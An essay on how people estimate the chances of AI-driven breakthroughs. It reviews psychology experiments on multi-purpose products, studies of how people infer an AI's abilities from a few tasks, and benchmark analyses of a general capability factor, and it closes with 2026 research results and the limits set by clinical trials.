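People can still like things that have many uses. Qin, Marien and colleagues (2023), in *How the environment evokes actions that lead to different goals*, cite several consumer studies in which people valued multi-purpose products more than single-purpose ones. In one, people were keener to buy a mobile phone that had an added function, such as solar charging. Qin and colleagues suggest that multi-purpose products are attractive because their owners can decide when and how to use them.

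Chernev's second experiment shows that people can value a product more overall while rating it lower than a specialist at each job. At equal prices, the all-in-one scored about 6 on both features, for a total of 12.1. Each specialist scored about 7.5 on its own feature and less than 3 on the other, for a total of about 10.3. People chose the all-in-one more than half the time. If shoppers weighted the two ratings and added them up, a specialist would score higher only for someone who gave its feature at least about 70% of the weight.

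Someone could likewise expect AI to be enormously valuable and still doubt that it will prevent Alzheimer's. A government deciding whether to pay for AI research may care mostly about the total benefit, while a family with a history of the disease cares about that one use. A forecaster who wants the probability of a particular cure can't infer it from people's enthusiasm for the technology as a whole.

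### From toothpaste to scientific discovery

Chernev's experiments are a reason to look for a similar discount in judgments of AI, but they can't be used to estimate its size. The students rated ordinary products, and they had no reason to doubt that a toothpaste can whiten teeth or prevent cavities. Someone judging a forecast about AI has to decide whether the machine will exist, whether it could make a discovery nobody has made, and how long the testing would take. The products had two uses, while a forecast may list a dozen breakthroughs. The ratings also measured how well a product works, and nobody in these studies estimated the probability of an event.

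Goal dilution could extend to judgments of AI fairly easily, since it requires only that people associate AI with other things. Someone who knows AI mainly as a way to write emails may only weakly associate it with Alzheimer's research. Adding new materials and mathematical proofs to the forecast would then weaken that association further. The effect may depend on how likely people already think success is. *Beyond Goal Commitment* found that the more people expected to reach a goal, the more effective they judged means that served several goals. Someone who already expects a cure for cancer may therefore be less troubled by a long list of other uses for AI.

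Compensatory reasoning should depend more on the setting. Chernev thinks it requires people to see the options as belonging together, to believe they have all the relevant information, and to expect the options to be about equally good overall. Detergents on one shelf at one price meet these conditions well. A general AI system and a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins may not, especially if people know that one cost far more to build. If that knowledge affects judgments as price did for detergent, people should discount the general system's effectiveness less.

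Amodei's essay also gives readers less reason to discount the AI, because it assumes an AI better than the leading specialists. People are more likely to use compensatory reasoning when they hear a vague claim that AI will help with Alzheimer's and compare the AI with an institute that has studied only that disease for decades. Admitting that AI cannot speed up some steps, such as cell growth, might make the other claims more believable, as the burn did for the mouthwash.

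Experiments that label software as a specialist or a generalist are more relevant to AI. Koh and Sundar (2010) reported that people trusted web agents that help them shop online more when the agents were presented as specialists. But trusting a shopping recommendation is different from believing that a program can do research. Researchers could test that belief more directly by showing all participants the same correct solution to a chemistry problem, telling half that it came from a chemistry system and half that it came from a general one, and asking everyone to estimate the chance that the system solves the next problem. Participants might even give the general system higher estimates if they expect an AI to be about equally able at everything.

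### When a cure-all deserves suspicion

It can be reasonable to expect a means with many uses to be less effective at each, because some uses draw on the same limited resource. A manufacturer who adds a whitener to toothpaste without raising the cost may have to put in less of something else, and a scientist who trains in five fields has less time for each. Whether learning many subjects makes an AI system worse or better at each one depends on how such systems work, which can't be learned from experience with products like toothpaste.

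A long list of uses can also be evidence about the honesty of the person who wrote it. In the late nineteenth century, Clark Stanley began selling a snake oil liniment in the United States for rheumatism, toothache, sore throat, animal bites and other ailments. Government chemists later found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley risked little by adding another ailment to the label, whereas the seller of a working remedy has more to lose from a claim that customers can see is false.

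Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that one remedy in ten works for a certain disease, and that sellers claim a long list of uses for 60% of the worthless remedies but only 10% of the working ones. The share of remedies with long lists that work is then

0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.02

By the same calculation, 20% of the remedies with short lists work. A customer who trusts the short list more is reasoning well, even if they know no chemistry.

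The inference is weaker when there is a known reason for one thing to have many uses. Penicillin treats syphilis, scarlet fever and many infected wounds because the bacteria responsible all build cell walls, and penicillin interferes with that process. Without this explanation, the list of uses might look as suspicious as Stanley's label. Viruses have no cell walls, so penicillin does nothing against them. A cure-all is more credible if its promoters can explain why it works in so many cases and where it will fail, and if other people have checked.

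By this standard, Amodei's forecast is better than a patent medicine label. He proposes a mechanism, a shortage of research talent, and he expects less from AI in some fields than in others. But he and Hassabis both run companies that sell AI, and a forecaster risks little by adding another disease until someone can test the claim. Their positions are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but not to dismiss the mechanism.

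Someone who remains suspicious can doubt either that the machine will be built or that it would produce each breakthrough. Suppose a skeptic suspects that promoters have exaggerated the odds of building it, and halves the probability of the capability in the opening example from 0.3 to 0.15. The chance of all five breakthroughs also halves, to about 0.049. If the skeptic instead halves each breakthrough's chance given the capability, from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance of all five falls to 0.003. In both cases, the probability of any single breakthrough is about 0.2. Goal dilution and compensatory reasoning would lead people to doubt each breakthrough, because they make the machine look weaker at every job. Suspicion of the promoters' claims about the machine itself supports only doubt that it will be built.

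## How people infer an AI system's general ability from a few tasks

People can also judge an AI system by what they have seen it do. Someone who has watched a chatbot correct an essay or get a sum wrong has some evidence about its other abilities, and their expectations for fields where they haven't seen it work depend on how far they extend that evidence. The experiments on this are more relevant to breakthroughs than those on shrimp and toothpaste, because the participants were judging AI. But they were predicting its performance on tasks such as trivia, school mathematics and parenting questions, and were not asked about discoveries.

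### One ability or several

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people think of an AI as having one ability or several. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI system or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose language models that scored about as well on each topic as the human partners.

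Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 16 sets, participants with a strong partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

To find out how people connected the four topics, the researchers used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. If a is the ability and d the difficulty, the probability of success is

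p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

so it is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises toward one as ability increases. The researchers' model then turns p into a score from 0 to 12, with some noise. Test designers normally apply this to the scores that students get. Kelly and colleagues applied it to the scores that participants expected, so that a measured how able they believed their partner to be.

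The researchers compared two versions of the model. One assumed that the partner had a single ability across all topics. The other assumed a separate ability for each of the four topics and estimated how closely those abilities were correlated. The researchers fitted both versions to the earlier sets and used them to predict participants' estimates for the last four. For AI partners, the separate-ability version assigned a typical probability of about 18% to the actual estimates, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random choice among the 13 possible scores. So people noticed that an AI could be better at one topic than another.

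Participants expected an AI's four abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even after feedback, although the true correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Because of this bias, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

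The AI partner in the experiment had a human pattern of strengths by design, because the researchers picked models topic by topic to match human scores. Participants who expected more uniform ability were wrong about this partner but could have been right about most AI, so the experiment does not show that people overestimate the correlations among real AI systems' abilities. Either way, people who expect uniform ability are unlikely to treat AI breakthroughs as independent. They are more likely to link them too closely and, after a first breakthrough, to put the chance of a second above the 0.64 justified in the opening example.

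### From one answer to the next

People do not always expect an AI system that succeeds at one task to succeed at all others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the "human generalization function", a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. They asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic.

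For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI system's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer changes people's beliefs about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%. For example, a mistake in chemistry makes people doubt that the AI system understands metabolism, but a correct answer about a sitcom does not affect their confidence in its arithmetic.

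These beliefs matter because people use a model for the tasks they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users realize that the first can only do arithmetic, they will use it only for that and always get right answers, but if they decide that the second is good at all mathematics, they will use it for all three subjects. The second model is more capable, yet a third of its answers will be wrong if the three subjects come up equally often.

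The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, scoring each on how well people's expectations matched its answers, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model that is probably right, but lowest (0.379) for users who need to be 99% sure because mistakes would have serious consequences. GPT-4 probably scored lowest for these users because it gets more of the first questions right, which makes people more confident about the next one even when it will get that one wrong.

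The result for high-stakes mistakes is weak evidence, however, because all eight models scored almost the same, between 0.379 and 0.392. People's average confidence in the wrong answers was therefore a little over 60% for every model. These expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would believe, not reports from people who had used each model.

Overestimating an AI could also reduce its benefits by changing how people divide their effort. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) analyze a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI capability, this makes the pair less productive as the AI improves. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits as it improves, but more slowly. Qi and Wang did not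 test these predictions on people.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. They call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task when an AI does it is

λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the person projects. People also assume that one ability determines success across a field, as in the simpler version of Kelly and colleagues' model. Failing a task that looks easy therefore suggests low ability, and succeeding at one that looks hard suggests high ability.

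Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT with people on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, while the adults they recruited solved 67%. ChatGPT did about as well on the problems that people found hard as on the easy ones. But 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT about half as much as it affects people.

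Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their prediction for another. As expected, a success raised their estimate more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. But difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success. When the share of people who got the problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher, the revised estimate was about 1.6 points higher after a success and 0.8 points higher after a failure. One possible reason for the difference is that participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a mistake on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

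People who expect AI to find the same tasks hard that humans do may also adopt it for everything or for nothing. If a single ability determines success, an AI that beats people at one kind of task should beat them at the others too. In a second experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to an AI or a human, saw the results, and then chose who would solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, while humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which gives 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using it on all of them.

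When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it like a chatbot, 34% of 59 participants used it for everything, compared with 15% of 58 when they described it as a "black box". An earlier, larger sample showed a similar drop, but the black-box group in that sample did not make the best choice more often, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to answers that people have already checked. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers and two useless ones. The useless answers came from misunderstandings a person might have in one group, and were equally useless but stranger in the other. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is a more human mistake than a recommendation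 for baby food.

Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result. Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents read too much into the strange mistakes, because Dewey is accurate overall and does not measure the similarity of two texts as a person would.

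### When people can see the pattern

An AI's mistakes on easy tasks do not always put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, with one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

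The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a real difference of two or three cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered the average bid. Easy errors did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than hard errors did.

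The experiments' results may differ because participants had different amounts of information. In the first mathematics experiment, they saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and had to guess the rest. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten results arranged roughly by difficulty, followed by a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people rely on a tool more when its strengths and weaknesses are clear, even if they differ from a human's. People trust calculators, for example, though a calculator can't hold a conversation. If so, people judge a system by what humans find difficult when they know little else about it, as is usually the case with future breakthroughs. But having a lot of information doesn't always help. A third of the participants introduced to Morgan still used it for everything after seeing 60 results.

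### From one task or system to another

Some beliefs about an AI system carry over even between unrelated tasks. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 Americans used one AI assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants whose confidence in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with 3 to 4 points more.

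Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to another as an error, because they think a rational person would judge each unrelated task separately. That standard is too strict for a system that may have a general capability, since success at one task would be evidence about the others. It was poor evidence in this experiment only because the researchers had scripted the AI's answers. Some of the carry-over may also come from people who are generally trusting and would rate an AI highly at everything.

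Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as probability theory requires. If people reacted to breakthroughs in the same way, the first breakthrough in the opening example would raise their estimate of the chance of the second from 0.31 to about 0.48, instead of to the correct 0.64. Someone could therefore see a link between fields that have little in common and still revise their beliefs too little after a success.

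Distrust can also spread from one AI system to another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on AI in public services such as law enforcement and the allocation of benefits. People generalized from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar result by Richardson and colleagues, who found that people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed badly.

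Whether such distrust is reasonable depends on what the systems have in common. Two chatbots trained in similar ways may well share a weakness, but one program's errors in calculating benefits are little evidence about another that designs drugs. If people don't make this distinction, a widely reported failure in a government office could make them doubt medical advances from a different kind of AI.

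### Old models and present beliefs

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on trivia, question pairs or school mathematics with current models, so the results are best read as a record of what people believed about the AI of 2023 and 2024, when participants had less experience with chatbots and the chatbots made more mistakes. The two experiments from 2026 don't fill this gap, because the researchers set the AI's error rate in advance.

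People may still judge AI by human standards, but how much this matters depends on the model. If an AI solves nearly every school mathematics problem, expecting it to do slightly worse on the hard ones makes little difference, and people would probably correct that belief quickly. The habit would matter more for research problems, where ordinary users have few results to learn from.

### Impressed by the chatbot, doubtful about the cures

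Someone who assumes that a chatbot is good at everything can still doubt a list of AI breakthroughs, as the item response formula shows. To use arbitrary numbers, suppose they believe that an AI has a single ability of 2, and that the difficulty is −1 for writing a good email, 0 for planning a trip and 5 for curing a major disease. The formula then gives the AI a 95% chance of success with the email, 88% with the trip and 5% with the cure.

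When the AI then does something impressive, the person raises their estimate of its ability to 3. The chance of a good email rises to 98%, and the chance of a good trip plan rises to 95%, even if the person has never seen the AI plan a trip. The chance of the cure more than doubles, but only to 12%. One success has raised the person's estimates for every other task, possibly by too much, but they still expect each attempt at a cure to fail.

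Researchers have worked on Alzheimer's for decades without finding a way to prevent it, so anyone who judges difficulty by human standards will rate a cure among the hardest tasks. That could make the 12% much too low if researchers have failed for reasons that would not hold back an AI, such as the limit on how much literature one person can read. The 12% would be about right, or even too high, if an AI would face the same obstacles.

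People may also see no connection between writing a good email and curing Alzheimer's, just as Vafa and colleagues' participants saw most pairs of questions as unrelated. Judging by the mathematics experiment, an AI proof of a famous conjecture should raise people's expectations of a cure more than the email would, because proving it is very hard for humans. But if people think of mathematics and medicine as separate abilities, the proof may change only what they expect in mathematics.

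Some of the doubt may come from bottlenecks such as clinical trials, which a cure faces and an email doesn't, rather than from the difficulty of the task. Compensatory reasoning may add to the doubt if the forecast compares AI with specialists.

This explanation combines results from different experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it by asking the same people both kinds of question. Researchers could show participants an AI succeeding at one task, then ask how likely it is to complete an everyday task, solve a hard research problem and lead to a cure within ten years. They could also ask how difficult each would be for human experts and how long the trials would take. If projection causes the doubt, people who think a problem is harder for humans should give the AI a lower chance of solving it, even when they agree with other participants about the AI's ability and the length of the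 trials.

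## How far one AI capability carries across fields

Whether people link an AI system's abilities too closely or too loosely depends on how closely those abilities go together. Developers run each new model on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. If success in mathematics, programming and chemistry depends on one ability, the models that do best in one of these subjects should usually do best in the others.

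### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists already had a method for testing whether people have a general ability that carries across tasks. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on different ones, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this. Researchers who apply the method to AI treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among the models as possible.

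If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If five benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance, the same share as any single benchmark. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, it explains 76%. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis in the strict sense also separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. With either method, researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers to see how many factors are stronger than chance would produce.

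In tests on people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Most studies of language models find a higher share. Krakauer finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors distinguishable from chance. An early study of this kind, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found about 66% for 591 models.

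The lowest figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its study, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, covers only benchmarks created since 2023. All the studies found one large factor, but they used different models, tests and statistical methods, so the gaps between their figures mean little.

Benchmarks from different fields also agree almost as well as benchmarks from the same field. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared how they ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

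### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to put all models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't do this for long, because after a few years the best models get nearly everything right. The index links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind.

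The formula is the one that Kelly and colleagues used for trivia scores, with one addition. A model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, without using the models' size or release date. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

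Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability score of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, which has the shallow slope, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has the steep one. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. At that level, Epoch AI's formula gives about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI.

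Epoch assumes a single capability to calculate its index, so the index cannot show that one exists. A ten-point gain also has no fixed meaning outside the tests. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Forecasters can extrapolate the index, but no score on it corresponds to being able to cure a disease.

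### What a common factor leaves open

Scores can rise together without any common ability. Suppose one team at an AI company works on a model's French and another on its arithmetic, and the teams share only a yearly release date. If both scores go from 20 to 40 to 60 to 80 over four releases, their correlation is 1, and one factor accounts for all of the variance in a factor analysis of the four models.

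Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score that a model's release date alone would predict. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor remained, so a model that was better at mathematics than others of its age was usually better at the rest too.

Differences in model size can also make scores on separate tasks rise and fall together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. A larger model may improve at each task for a separate reason, such as remembering more facts about sports and more rules of grammar.

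Kearns argues that the dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance, was mostly a stand-in for size. In Kearns's preferred model, size influences the abilities directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve, and two factors explaining 41% and 36% replace the dominant one. But using the S-shaped curve without size produced nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The number of factors seems to depend more on how researchers convert scores into abilities than on whether they include size.

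Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs success at unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

A second, much smaller component in Epoch's data gives some support to the contingent view. Models that rank high on it are good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the gains apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence because the component is barely distinguishable from chance. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may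 be stronger evidence, though training on such data could also improve other abilities.

Krakauer reports signs that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

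Breakthroughs in the contingent world would still not be independent, because they would share a cause in a developer with enough money to work on everything. They would tend to come in the fields that the developer chose to fund. There might be little progress on a disease that few customers asked about, even while the index kept rising.

These studies also bear on whether compensatory reasoning is justified for AI. If learning one subject weakened a model's ability in another, models of the same size should show negative correlations between tasks. In Kearns's data, the average correlation stayed clearly positive after controlling for size, and only some pairs were slightly negative. Krakauer found mostly negative correlations after removing the common factor, averaging −0.24. But measuring five scores from their common average forces them to offset one another, which by itself pushes the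 average correlation to about −0.25. Trade-offs could still exist but be hidden if some companies have better data and engineers, because their models would then be better at everything despite the trade-offs.

### Intelligence and "betterness"

An older objection is that "intelligence" is not a single thing that a developer could improve all at once. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, funnier and finally powerful enough to rule the world. The story is silly because "better" just refers to the many things people want. Hanson thinks people use "intelligent" in much the same way, for anything with many useful mental capabilities. Making something broadly smarter would then mean improving many of those capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

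Hanson was arguing against the fear that one machine could rapidly improve itself and take over. But his objection applies equally to Hassabis's plan, since "solve intelligence" would be thousands of steps if Hanson is right. Hanson allows one exception. Removing a handicap that affects many capabilities can improve them all at once, as when a sedative wears off. A shortage of computing power may have been such a handicap for AI.

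The blogger Scott Alexander answers objections like this one in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by arguing that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way as strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs, so the word "strength" saves time, even though nobody thinks that strength is a single substance. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

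Hanson could accept those correlations and still say that someone has to improve each ability separately. Alexander's other argument is harder to answer. Researchers spent decades building expert knowledge of grammar or vision into their programs, but general learning methods with more data and computing power outperformed those programs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson. This result supports the deep view because developers did not need a separate theory for each ability. But developers have since spent money on specialized training data, which is closer to what Hanson would have expected.

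In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even human intelligence is general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not hard to write. They also cite a theorem that no learning method is best for every problem, and infer that a system that spends limited resources on fewer tasks will usually do better at them. Hassabis has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these.

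A forecast of many breakthroughs doesn't require either side to be right about this, because the system only has to be good at research in the fields on the list, not at every computable problem. If a specialized program would do a job better, a general system that can write software could build one.

### Research by general systems in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with little sign that anyone had adapted it to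 each problem.

A month earlier, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is better evidence that the agents could carry out a method than that they could invent one.

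In November Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the claim that some of these codes are secure, according to The Record's article *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

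Few human researchers could contribute to all these subjects, so the results are good evidence of breadth within mathematics, but weaker evidence about medicine. The opening example shows why if we give it three possibilities: a general capability (probability 0.3), an ability confined to mathematics (0.3), or neither (0.4). Suppose a given famous proof has a probability of 0.8 with either ability and 0.1 with neither, while a cure has a probability of 0.8 with the general capability and 0.1 otherwise.

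The probability of the cure starts at 0.31, and one proof raises it to about 0.42. No number of further proofs can raise it above 0.45, because proofs are equally likely with either ability. A result in laboratory biology would be more informative than another hundred proofs.

AI does less well at some more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's capability index, but Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Fable, so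 a single capability score evidently leaves out something that matters at work.

Epoch's test and the mathematical results involved different models, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the ones that found the proofs. The two kinds of work also differ in how easy they are to check. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that a computer can verify. A 9% success rate is very useful on problems where a computer can quickly pick out the successes, but not on an employee's assignments, where a colleague has to find the mistakes. In medicine, checking an answer can require a clinical trial.

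### Breakthroughs of very different difficulty

Critics argue that doubling the human lifespan may be far harder than finding a mathematical proof. They object to lists of AI's benefits that put the two alongside a cure for one disease, as if a machine capable of one would soon manage the others. Even within mathematics, OpenAI's model made progress on 372 problems but none on about 3,600 others.

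Differences in difficulty lower the chance that every breakthrough on a list will happen. In the opening example, each of the five breakthroughs has a probability of 0.8 if the capability arrives, so the probability of all five is 0.33. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.77 and 0.4, the expected number of breakthroughs is still four, but the chance of all five falls to 0.26, mostly because of the last one. A forecaster who gives every breakthrough the same probability will therefore be too confident about the complete list.

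One reply is that nobody knows which tasks will be harder for a machine than others. Walking is easier than chess for people but was harder for computers. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar mismatch in school mathematics, where the problems that people found hard were little harder for ChatGPT than the rest.

Believers can add that capability keeps rising, so later models may solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 points on Epoch AI's scale for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best model's score on this scale had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the improvement would take about one year for ARC-AGI and two and a half for WeirdML. But Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only because models have already scored on it, so nobody can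 place an unsolved problem in medicine on the same scale.

### From discovery to benefit

Intelligence is also "only one factor in progress", as the writer Kevin Kelly put it in a list of objections discussed in The New Atlantis. Amodei agrees, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists define marginal returns as the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Research may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it is short of data or has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei also lists laws and human habits, systems too chaotic to predict, and the laws of physics as limits.

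Pure mathematics has few of these limits, but medicine has most of them. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* A more intelligent machine might have found the drug sooner, but patients would still need time to respond to it. A drug that an AI discovered tomorrow would usually have to pass the earlier phases too.

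The Gradient illustrates how a slow step limits overall gains with an imagined economy that only writes think pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. It would roughly double if it initially split its time equally between the two and needed them in fixed proportion, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) is about 2. Research has the same problem if an AI can summarize papers instantly but people still have to move fluids between test tubes.

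If a project's steps must happen one after another, and a fraction f of its time goes to steps that can't be made faster, the whole project can speed up by at most 1 ÷ f. Amodei expects biology to move about ten times faster. Such a project can speed up that much only if the fixed steps take up no more than a tenth of its current length, or if AI finds a way to shorten or avoid them.

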